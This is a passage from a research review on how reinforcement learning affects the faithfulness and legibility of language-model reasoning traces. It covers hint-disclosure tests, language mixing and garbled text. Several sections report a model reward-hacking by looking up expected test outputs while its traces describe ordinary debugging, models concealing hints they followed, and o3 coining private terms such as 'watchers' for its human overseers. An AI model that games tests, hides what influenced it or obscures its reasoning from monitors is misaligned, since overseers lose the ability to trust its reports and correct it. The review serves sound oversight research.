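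Boppana and colleagues did not test either large model before its reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether training changed anything. But the results do make it harder to interpret experiments that compare models before and after training. A model that gets better at a task may need its trace less, which would lower the trace's causal importance even if nothing were wrong with the reward. This can't be the main pattern in Yu and colleagues' results, where the largest gains in accuracy came with rising causal importance scores, but it might explain some of the declines.

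### Disclosing the influence of a hint

A trace can affect the answer and still leave out something else that affected it. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If the model switches to D, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

Reasoning models do better on this test than ordinary ones. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where that influence changed its answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. The advantage varied with the hint. When a user replied that the answer seemed wrong and asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model described this as the reason it changed its answer.

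The gap between 59% and 7% may arise less because final-answer training encourages disclosure than because ordinary training suppresses it. Chua and Evans point out that developers usually train ordinary models with reward models that score the whole response, and these may score a confident argument for D higher than an admission that the model deferred to the hint. When they used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it strongly favored responses that concealed the hint.

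Disclosure rates also vary widely among reasoning models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 with openly available parameters and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the reward.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed two models through 800 steps of GRPO, with rewards for correct answers and proper format. The models had 1.5 and 4 billion parameters and had already learned to write long traces. A judge model read each trace and decided whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the judge identified correctly, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it identified correctly. A judge that correctly identified 80% of the influenced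 answers and 75% of the uninfluenced ones would produce a score of 0.60, and one that flipped a coin would produce 0.25.

| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All kinds combined | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat overstated, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to show a gain even if nothing has changed. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. Instruction-following tasks, which require the model to satisfy explicit constraints, helped most, perhaps because they reward close attention to the prompt. Better disclosure did go with more attention to the prompt, but also with less attention from the answer to the trace (attention is the mechanism by which a model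 draws on earlier tokens). Xiong and colleagues warn that a trace could mention everything relevant in the prompt and still be a rationalization.

They also ran a more direct test, replacing the conclusion of a trace and checking whether the answer changed to match. For the larger model, the results mostly agreed with the disclosure scores. For the smaller one, the results agreed on mathematics but less consistently elsewhere.

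Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found instead that a model became less likely to mention the hints it followed as training went on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, rewarding only the final answer, and tested it at intervals on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. The model had not learned to write long reasoning traces before this training, which may explain why the result differs from Xiong and colleagues'. Jia and colleagues also used a different measure, counting only disclosures, while Xiong and colleagues' score penalizes false alarms as well.

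Models were less likely to mention a shortcut when training itself offered one. In one of Jia and colleagues' experiments, a small model solved arithmetic problems that came with a guess, which was right three times in four. The model learned to follow the guess but rarely mentioned it. In another experiment, a model repaired faulty programs and was rewarded for passing a set of visible tests. It learned to write programs that looked up the expected outputs. These programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, yet the model's reasoning traces described ordinary debugging. In these experiments, the shortcut earned the reward more often than doing the task as intended, and nothing in the reward favored admitting its use.

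Jia and colleagues made the traces more open about hints by changing how the parameters were updated, without changing the reward. Only the tokens of the trace, not those of the prompt or the answer, contributed directly to the update. The mathematics model then followed wrong hints about as often as before but kept mentioning them, in about 90% of cases by the looser of two criteria. Its accuracy without hints did not fall.

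Their work also shows why the rate at which a model discloses hints can't be used to measure how much its answers depend on its written reasoning. On science questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the trace shifted Qwen3-8B's answers less than the other model's. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the blocking measure, but it could also mean that Qwen3-8B depended less on its trace.

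Reports on other kinds of model are similarly mixed. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) finds that traces from models that process both images and text often became less faithful during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that, at the largest scale, reinforcement learning does not materially reduce how well a reader of the trace can detect properties of a model's behavior. That is reassuring about the company's frontier models, but a trace can still help catch misbehavior even if many of its lines had no effect on the answer.

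## Mixing of languages within a trace

A trace can determine the answer and still be hard to read. The best-known examples come from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and proper format, and gave it no worked examples to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but DeepSeek reported that its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The company attributed the mixing to the base model's training text, which covered many languages but especially those two.

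### How DeepSeek changed the training

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a conversational style, and a language model used these as examples to rewrite more. To remove language mixing, DeepSeek told this model to translate each trace into the language of its question, and people checked the results. The rewriting also led R1 to write "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek warns that this style reflects its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

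During the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 200-word trace with 190 words in the target language gets a language reward of 0.95. DeepSeek added this reward to the others, so its effect depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose that all eight responses to a question are correct, seven are entirely in English and one is 95% English. Without the language reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. With it, the mixed response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, the same as if the mixed response had been the only wrong one. If four of the eight were wrong, a correct response that was 95% English would get +0.92, compared with +1.02 for a correct one entirely in English. The language reward therefore has the most influence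 on questions that the model already answers reliably, which may be one reason it reduces accuracy only slightly.

*LANG* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the reward is 1 if the language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer therefore gets 0 if its trace is in the wrong language.

### The cost in accuracy

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model than R1 that had learned from the same example traces. With the reward, accuracy was comparable in mathematics and slightly lower in coding, but DeepSeek published these results as a chart without exact figures. Later studies cite the drop as evidence that mixing helps R1 to reason, although DeepSeek did not run this comparison on R1 itself.

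The same experiment shows that readable examples alone were not enough to keep the model to one language. Its language consistency declined during training without the language reward but remained stable with it.

### Reasoning that moves into English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a more extreme change, which it calls cross-lingual collapse. The researchers translated GSM8K into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and trained three small models with GRPO on each translation separately. OLMo2-1B had learned mainly from English text, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B had more multilingual training. The researchers measured accuracy and the share of words in each trace that were in the question's language, ignoring mathematical notation. They did not grade whether the steps were valid. The table shows some of the GSM8K results.

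| Model | Language | Accuracy, before → after | Words in that language, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | Japanese | 7.2% → 52.6% | 86.2% → 2.3% |
| OLMo2-1B | Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
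| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

OLMo2 switched to English in all five languages. The other two models switched in only two of their ten runs, Llama in Ukrainian and Qwen in Thai. The switches were fast. Llama's traces went from mostly Ukrainian to almost entirely English between steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy jumped in the same period.

The researchers think the model occasionally tries English, succeeds more often when it does, and so receives more reward for English traces. The theory predicts this selection effect when one way of writing succeeds more often than another. Harder problems seem to strengthen the effect. Qwen's Korean traces were still 94% Korean after 2,000 steps on GSM8K, but only 14.5% Korean when the training data also included harder problems.

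However, switching to English isn't always necessary for a large gain. Llama gained 16 points in Thai while its traces stayed mostly Thai, about as much as it gained in Ukrainian by switching.

The researchers tried three ways to keep Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian. A language reward like DeepSeek's prevented the collapse almost completely, but accuracy rose noticeably less than without it. Training on four languages at once kept the traces about 80% Ukrainian. Limiting sampling during training to the most probable tokens, which together made up 80% of the probability, also kept the traces about 80% Ukrainian. This limit made English openings rarer, so GRPO had fewer of them to reinforce.

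| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian words on GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| Ukrainian only | 0.3% | 70.9% | 47.6% |
| Ukrainian only, restricted sampling | 81.9% | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 79.6% | 63.5% | 33.2% |

The models that kept to Ukrainian retained more than half of the improvement on school problems but almost none on competition problems. The language may not account for all of this loss, because restricted sampling also limits the variety of solutions the model can learn from.

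*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compares a reward for reasoning in English with a reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt. Both rewards controlled the language of the reasoning well for the languages used in training. With multilingual training, reasoning in English was 6.6 points more accurate. The English reward sometimes failed when the model rarely wrote English in response to the training prompts, because there was little English to reinforce.

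### Where mixing occurs

Studies of language mixing don't always distinguish it from a complete change of language, such as answering a Ukrainian question entirely in English. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, tested models including DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained on its outputs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They used logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars in six languages, and multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. A program identified the language of each line, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution, which is higher when the languages are more evenly represented.

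They found the most mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Mixing generally increased with difficulty and was higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects. The final answers mostly remained in the language of the question. The entropy describes the average distribution over many traces, so a model that wrote half its traces in English and half in French would score the same as one that used both languages equally in every trace.

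In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected 7,000 traces from 15 models responding to prompts in 18 languages. Most non-English prompts led to traces dominated by English, but prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to traces dominated by Chinese. The models commonly quoted part of the question in its original language and then reasoned about it in another, or translated the question before reasoning about it.

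Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied how QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, switches between Chinese and English. When given MATH-500 problems in Chinese, the model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers, compared with 0.6% when given the problems in English. It often inserted a single English term, such as "undefined" or "polynomial long division", and it also wrote stock phrases like "wait a minute" in English. Sometimes it changed language altogether when it was stuck, but often it still didn't find the solution.

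### Forcing a single language

To test whether switching helps, Li and colleagues blocked English words in the model's responses to Chinese problems but allowed mathematical notation. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points, or about 28 problems. But on 118 problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the model did better when it had to reason in Chinese. The researchers suggest that the model is better at such problems in Chinese but switches to English by default.

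Even the drop on MATH-500 doesn't show that mixing is better than using one language. The model solved 92.6% of the English versions with almost no mixing, compared with 90.6% of the Chinese versions with frequent mixing, so the benefit may have come from access to English. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking words may itself reduce performance, because a model about to write "undefined" has to continue the sentence some other way.

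They also tested individual switches by comparing the final answer with and without each one. Of 2,670 switches on the examination problems, some natural and some forced, about 76% made no difference to whether the answer was correct, 14% helped and 10% hurt. They did not compare these effects with those of replacing a word with a synonym in the same language, which could also change the rest of a long trace. When a small network chose which switches to block or force, accuracy improved by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the examination problems, but these gains varied considerably between splits of the data.

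Wang and colleagues had three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solve logic puzzles while restricting their traces to particular scripts instead of particular languages. Forcing the models to reason in Latin script raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115% in relative terms. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, accuracy was lowest when the models had to use the puzzle's own script. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, the models were about as accurate when restricted to the puzzle's own script as when free to choose, and less accurate when forced to use a different script.

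Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one. If alternating between English and Chinese were itself useful, this setting should have had an advantage. The result fits better with the idea that models reason best in the languages they know best. But the test can't rule out benefits from mixing languages that share a script, such as English and French.

Gentler controls may do less damage than blocking words. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports that controlling the language of reasoning lowers accuracy. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) started each trace with a word in the question's language, such as "D'accord" for French. Traces then matched the language of the question in every language tested except Swahili. With these opening words, the model, which was trained with a new variant of GRPO, was still more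 accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. Because the training differed, this comparison doesn't show how the opening words affected accuracy.

### Three explanations

If mixing languages aids reasoning, mixed traces should earn more reward and become more common during training. Li and colleagues checked this at several points in the GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using English problems. The share of responses that switched languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones at the first four checkpoints but lower at step 1,200. This reversal is weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with only 64 responses per checkpoint, of which nine would have been in a single language at step 1,200. The earlier differences are correlations, so they don't establish that mixing improved the scores.

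Another possibility is that models learn to mix languages in pre-training and a final-answer reward doesn't change this. Li and colleagues found switches in 14.8% of the Chinese responses from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, and in 8.8% after training on mostly single-language examples and human preferences. QwQ-32B, a later reasoning model from the same family, switched in 29.2% of its responses, but those responses were about three times as long as the base model's, and it switched only slightly more often per token. Li and colleagues call their claim that RLVR causes mixing preliminary, because the models they compared had also gone through other kinds of training.

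Imitation alone can also cause mixing. On the logic puzzles, Wang and colleagues measured more mixing in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs than in the same models before that training. DeepSeek had removed mixed-language traces from the training data, so the models were probably not copying the mixing. The reasoning problems in the data were mainly in English and Chinese, and the models may have switched to those languages when a question in Hindi or Arabic required long reasoning.

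Wang and colleagues also found that, for Hindi questions, the model's intermediate layers favored Latin script, and that this preference and the use of Latin script in the traces both increased as puzzles became harder. These results fit the idea that the mixing reflects a preference the model already has, but with only seven difficulty levels, any two quantities that rise steadily will be strongly correlated. The researchers acknowledge that they did not trace the mixing to any stage of training and did not test R1-Zero.

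The third explanation is drift. If switching languages makes no difference to the reward, it can become more common by chance. DeepSeek penalized R1-Zero for moving away from a reference model, but replaced that reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its original behavior for long. The ablation on the smaller model is also consistent with drift, because suppressing the mixing made little difference to mathematical accuracy.

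Selection of the more successful language explains the collapse into English much more convincingly than drift does, because the collapse was sudden, always went in the same direction and came with higher accuracy. For R1-Zero, which mixed two languages that it could use well, habit and drift seem at least as likely as a benefit to reasoning. Neither habit nor drift requires the reinforced errors that Wen and colleagues suspected.

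It isn't clear how much R1-Zero mixed languages. In Li and colleagues' test, R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of responses to Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% for R1, which DeepSeek had trained to avoid mixing. Li and colleagues always selected the most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled at random, so their test may have missed occasional switches.

### Reading a mixed trace

A mixed trace can be valid. In one example from Li and colleagues, QwQ-32B-Preview converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It correctly calculates the distance from the origin as √(0² + 3²) = 3. It then explains in Chinese that the usual formula for the angle divides by x, ends the sentence with the English word "undefined", and works out the angle from the point's position on the positive y-axis. Only a reader who knows both languages can follow every step.

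A trace can switch languages smoothly and still reason poorly. Lin and Jurgens had a language model rate whether switches read naturally and whether the words had the right meaning. Correct answers were more likely in traces with more accurate word choice, but less likely in traces with more natural switches. In responses to Burmese prompts, the switches often read well but used the wrong terms. The naturalness ratings are fairly rough, as their correlation with human scores was only 0.45 on another collection of mixed-language text.

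The language reward doesn't measure any of this. The polar-coordinates question was in Chinese, so the reward would give that trace a lower score than a page of Chinese words in random order. There is also no reason to expect the reward to remove the nonsense words that readers have found in R1's traces. But it does address a practical problem. Llama's collapsed traces were about 97% English and probably easy for an English speaker to read, while someone who had asked the question in Ukrainian might not understand them at all.

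## Garbled text in the traces of released models

Some reasoning traces contain text that makes no sense in any language. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (Arun Jose, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge the legibility of traces from 14 models.

Ten of these were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1's outputs. Jose gave them questions from GPQA-Diamond without the usual answer choices, which made the questions harder. He divided each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters, and GPT-4o scored each chunk for illegibility. A score of 1 meant the text was fluent, 3 meant it was somewhat condensed, and anything above 5 meant it was hard to follow.

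One chemistry question asks how many products can form when a certain bromobenzene reacts with sodium amide. The opening passage of R1's trace, which scored 1, restates the question normally. A later passage, which scored 5, contains "benz Sibelius", apparently in place of "benzyne". A passage near the end, which scored 8, includes the words "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one, different fates". R1 then gives its answer, 2.

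Every reasoning model except Claude sometimes wrote illegible text, but always returned to clear prose for the final answer. The garbling tended to come late in a trace, and it was worse on harder questions even after Jose adjusted for trace length. It had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose concluded that reinforcement learning had probably caused it.

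### The same model on a different server

Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting openly available models. The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist had often used R1 through the same service and found its traces long but fluent. But some of the hosts seemed to have set the model up badly. Their copies occasionally produced strings of unrelated words in both traces and final answers, and Jose's R1 excerpts looked very similar to that output.

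For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (April 2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on 100 questions, with three traces for each. The only intended change was using Novita as the host instead of Targon.

| Host | Average score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 5 or more | Scored 7 or more | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 79.3% | 34.9% | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
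| Novita | 2.3 | 33% | 0.5% | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

Jose's paper reports a higher share of badly garbled traces, with 29.4% scoring 7 or more. Nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the published data, but the difference between the hosts is large with either figure. No Novita trace scored above 5, and GPT-4o attributed the few scores of 5 to repetition, unclear phrasing and dense chemical notation.

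The legible copies of R1 do not appear to have been the defective ones. Before the rerun, Jose had recalled that the hosts with legible traces were running a quantized R1, which stores the model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, and this could have made their copies worse. But Targon and Novita both appear to have used the same 8-bit precision, and Novita's copy gave fewer wrong answers. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged at least 7, Targon's copy was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%.

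Those questions seem to have been difficult for both copies, since Novita's was wrong only 29% of the time overall. So garbling may be linked to difficulty even if the server caused it. A badly configured model might be more likely to produce garbled text when it has no strong prediction for the next word.

Jose found the rerun convincing. He replied that bad hosting had contaminated his R1 results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also said he should have tested how well each host's copy performed, instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

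Other serving settings also affect the output. Jose had noticed that a lower temperature, which makes the model favor its most probable tokens more strongly, reduced the garbling. On a third host, Azure, R1 often gave no final answer, apparently because the trace had used all the tokens allowed.

A faulty server doesn't fully explain the garbled text, because it should sometimes garble the final answer as well. Nostalgebraist had seen this happen elsewhere, but Jose's models always answered clearly, perhaps because the answers were too short to be garbled. DeepSeek's own service no longer offers R1, so these results can't be compared with an official deployment.

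Still, the rerun removes most of the evidence that reinforcement learning made R1 write nonsense. It doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning did so to R1-Zero, whose traces DeepSeek itself reported were hard to read. Repeating Jose's test on R1-Zero would be difficult and expensive because no hosted version is still available.

### What the judge counted as illegible

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (April 2026) describes another attempt to reproduce Jose's results. It also found no garbled text, but it used Novita for R1 too, so it isn't an independent test of the hosting. The most illegible trace scored 5. In it, R1 works out the product of a four-step chemical synthesis early on, then repeatedly tries to determine how the atoms are arranged in space and decides that the question doesn't require it. The trace is tedious, but a chemist could read it. GPT-4o also rescored Jose's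 old R1 traces and gave much the same scores, so a change in the judge can't explain the difference.

QwQ's traces, by contrast, were about as illegible as in Jose's data, or possibly worse. But when the author had several other models score them with the same instructions, the scores varied considerably from judge to judge.

GPT-4o's illegibility scores also seem to reflect features other than nonsense. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and when GPT-4o-mini translated a sample of passages in non-Latin scripts, it rated almost all of them coherent in context. Yet traces with at least 100 Chinese characters were much more likely to get a high illegibility score, as were traces with many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm". A bilingual reader can follow the Chinese, and expressions of doubt are not illegible in themselves. Repetition did not seem to raise the scores.

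This makes it harder to interpret Jose's finding about difficult questions. Models tend to mix languages more on harder questions, and they probably hesitate more too. A judge that penalizes both would rate traces on hard questions as less legible even if none contained nonsense.

### Whether QwQ uses the garbled text

Jose suspects that the QwQ results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident. These results include his main test of whether garbled text helps the model. He cut each trace at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and made QwQ answer immediately from the part before the cut. This increased wrong answers by 36%.

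The abstract of his paper instead gives a 53% drop in accuracy. The two figures are compatible if both are relative changes, every answer counts as right or wrong, and QwQ was right about 40% of the time with its full traces. Accuracy would then fall from about 40% to 19%, a drop of 53%, and wrong answers would rise from about 60% to 81%, an increase of 36%.

Jose took the result to mean that the illegible text was useful to the model. One commenter on *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* objected that the cut also removes any sensible text that comes later. Suppose a model solves the pens problem by writing "3 × 12 = 36. lantern lantern hence. 36 − 6 = 30." Cutting the trace at the first "lantern" also removes the subtraction, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't show that the illegible words were useful.

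Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. The smaller chunks make it less likely that he discarded much legible text from the chunk where the garbling began. But he still removed everything after the cut, so the commenter's objection still applies.

Cutting a legible trace short would probably lower accuracy too, since the models that Boppana and colleagues tested on GPQA-Diamond did worse when forced to answer early. The drop would show that the garbled text itself is useful only if it were larger than the drop from cutting legible traces at similar points.

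A second commenter argued that removing or cutting off part of a trace puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, which can reduce accuracy by itself. Letting QwQ continue its reasoning would not have solved this, because Jose found that it often wrote at least as much again. The second commenter suggested deleting the nonsense, training the model on the cleaned traces to get it used to them, and then measuring its accuracy. They were 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3% for any of the models in the study.

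Jose had considered a similar experiment but never ran it. He expected a larger drop for models whose traces are as garbled as those of OpenAI's o3, partly because he doubts that a judge can tell which words matter. When he asked a Claude model to explain one garbled passage, he got back only a statement that it was confused. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* proposes another version of the experiment that replaces the nonsense with dots, in case the model only needs the extra tokens for computation.

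In another test, Jose sampled 100 QwQ traces for each of 100 questions and, without cutting them, checked whether their legibility was related to getting the answer right. The average correlation was only 0.061, a size that would account for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness (0.061² ≈ 0.004). More legible traces did better on some questions and worse on others.

This is evidence against the idea that QwQ has developed a private notation that works better than ordinary language. Random errors in the legibility scores would push the correlation toward zero, which weakens this evidence. As Jose points out, garbled text might also be better than writing nothing, even if it is no better than legible reasoning.

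*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes an experiment in which QwQ was given complete traces and answered several times from each. Its answers were correct more often when the traces were less legible, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

Jose's preferred explanation is a loose form of vestigial reasoning, in which meaningless text still prompts the model to take the next useful step. He cites research in which reinforcement learning worked better when it ignored the 80% of tokens the model was most certain about. The most important tokens there tended to connect one line of reasoning to the next. Jose suggests that strong training might concentrate on these connecting tokens and neglect the words around them. This would explain how text could become garbled without becoming more effective, but he didn't test this idea.

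### The vocabulary of o3

Unlike the R1 nonsense, whose words look almost randomly chosen, the odd text in o3's traces repeats a small set of words. In a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, these included "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage". The Decoder reported that they appeared far more often in the traces than in ordinary web text. Some terms had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed connected with breaking rules. Others, such as "illusions", changed meaning from one use to the next.

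*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) examines how some of these terms developed by comparing versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. Early on, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" in its traces. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean something monitoring or scoring it from outside the given scenario. It also used "Redwood", probably after the AI safety organization Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. In the five test scenarios, "Redwood" was more common than "OpenAI".

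The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms. A sentence about what "the watchers" might check reads like normal English, so a judge that looks for nonsense would probably approve it even though its meaning is partly illegible.

These comparisons follow a single model through its training, so they are better evidence about reinforcement learning than comparisons between different models. But the post does not specify whether the rewards depended only on final answers. The most garbled phrases may also come from safety training, since one of the researchers reported in an online discussion that repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim" were much less common before o3's safety training than in the released model. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* compared the traces from before safety training to the commenter's private notes. OpenAI has released only a few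 of these earlier traces, so outsiders can't check how typical they are.

In GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model OpenAI released in February 2026, about 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo Research made these measurements, which appear in the model's system card (a report that accompanies a release). The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence, but they were more common when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. The non-Latin text is therefore mostly language mixing, though it seems to occur alongside garbling.

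### Whether weaker models can follow a trace

Judges disagree about legibility, but it can be measured without their opinions. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use the traces of stronger ones in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

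They gave two small models, with 3.8 billion and about one billion parameters, the first part of a trace and had them finish the problem. They repeated this with longer parts, up to the whole trace. The trace's transfer utility is the average accuracy over all these lengths. For example, if a small model were right 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% at the end, the transfer utility would be 55%.

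A trace that revealed the answer in its first line would also score highly, so the researchers added a measure of how evenly the useful information is spread. For each trace, they recorded the first cut at which the small model answered correctly. They then calculated the entropy of these positions, scaled from 0 (all at the same point) to 1 (spread evenly).

The table shows eight of the 12 models, with 1 as the best rank in each column.

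| Model | Accuracy | Transfer utility | Evenness | Shortness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

According to the paper's abstract, the most accurate models have the lowest transfer utility. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among the four most accurate models and rank first and third in transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. From the overall ranks of the 12 models, we calculated a correlation of −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

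Transfer utility correlates more strongly with length (+0.68), perhaps because longer traces leave out fewer of the steps that a weak model needs. But length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for it. The ranking also changed little when they excluded the parts of traces in which the right answer had already appeared.

R1 and QwQ do well on this test even though both looked illegible in Jose's study. R1 probably does well because the garbling in that study came from the host. QwQ may do well because the researchers measured transfer utility only on problems that all the large models had solved, and garbling is probably least common on such easy problems. The test also depends more on whether a trace includes the necessary steps than on how it words them, so it is closer to sufficiency than to legibility as defined earlier. A small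 model may be able to ignore some nonsense and pick up the useful lines.

The researchers also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak model can check a trace for errors. They had a larger model insert a wrong answer into the middle of a trace and carry it through to the end, then asked the weak model whether the trace was correct. On mathematics, the weak model raised far fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher transfer utility, and the rank correlation between transfer utility and the share of flagged traces that were wrong was 0.90. The relationship was nearly as strong on the logic puzzles (0.82). On the science questions, it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length, probably because the weak models lacked the knowledge to check the facts.

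Natural errors were harder to detect than inserted ones. The researchers measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged traces that are wrong with the share of wrong traces that are flagged. On mathematics, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's traces, but only from 0.90 to 0.85 for R1's. This comparison is less controlled because the natural errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, and the problems may have differed in difficulty from one model to another.

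Adding an existing reward model to the training would probably not improve transfer utility. The researchers scored the same traces with two reward models that judge whole responses and one that judges individual steps. On problems that all 12 models had solved, none of the scores was meaningfully related to transfer utility. Step rewards might make reasoning more valid without making it easier for a weaker model to follow.

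### Why released models cannot isolate the reward

None of these comparisons can show what a final-answer reward does by itself. Jose's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1 and R1-Zero comes closest, but DeepSeek trained all three from the same base model in different ways, rather than training R1 and R1-Zero from V3. V3 also wasn't trained to write long traces, and most of the garbling appeared late in a trace. R1's training also included readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language.

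Qwen3's developers twice trained it to imitate clean traces, including once after a stage of reinforcement learning. Any garbling the reward caused may therefore have partly disappeared by the time Jose tested the model.

Claude's readable traces are equally hard to interpret. Jose takes them as a sign that a leading model can reason well in legible prose, so training for legibility might not reduce performance much. But he notes that the Claude models gained less from writing out their reasoning than other leading models did, which could mean that they had less training on final answers. Anthropic may also have trained them in ways that favor readable traces, directly or as a side effect.

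Legibility can differ greatly between models without any difference in the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was trained to imitate R1's outputs and had no reinforcement learning from DeepSeek, yet it ranks tenth for transfer utility, while R1 ranks third. The gap could come from the distilled model's smaller size, its own base model or imperfect imitation.

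## Training experiments on legibility

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on a final-answer reward and had people read its text to see how the reward affected legibility.

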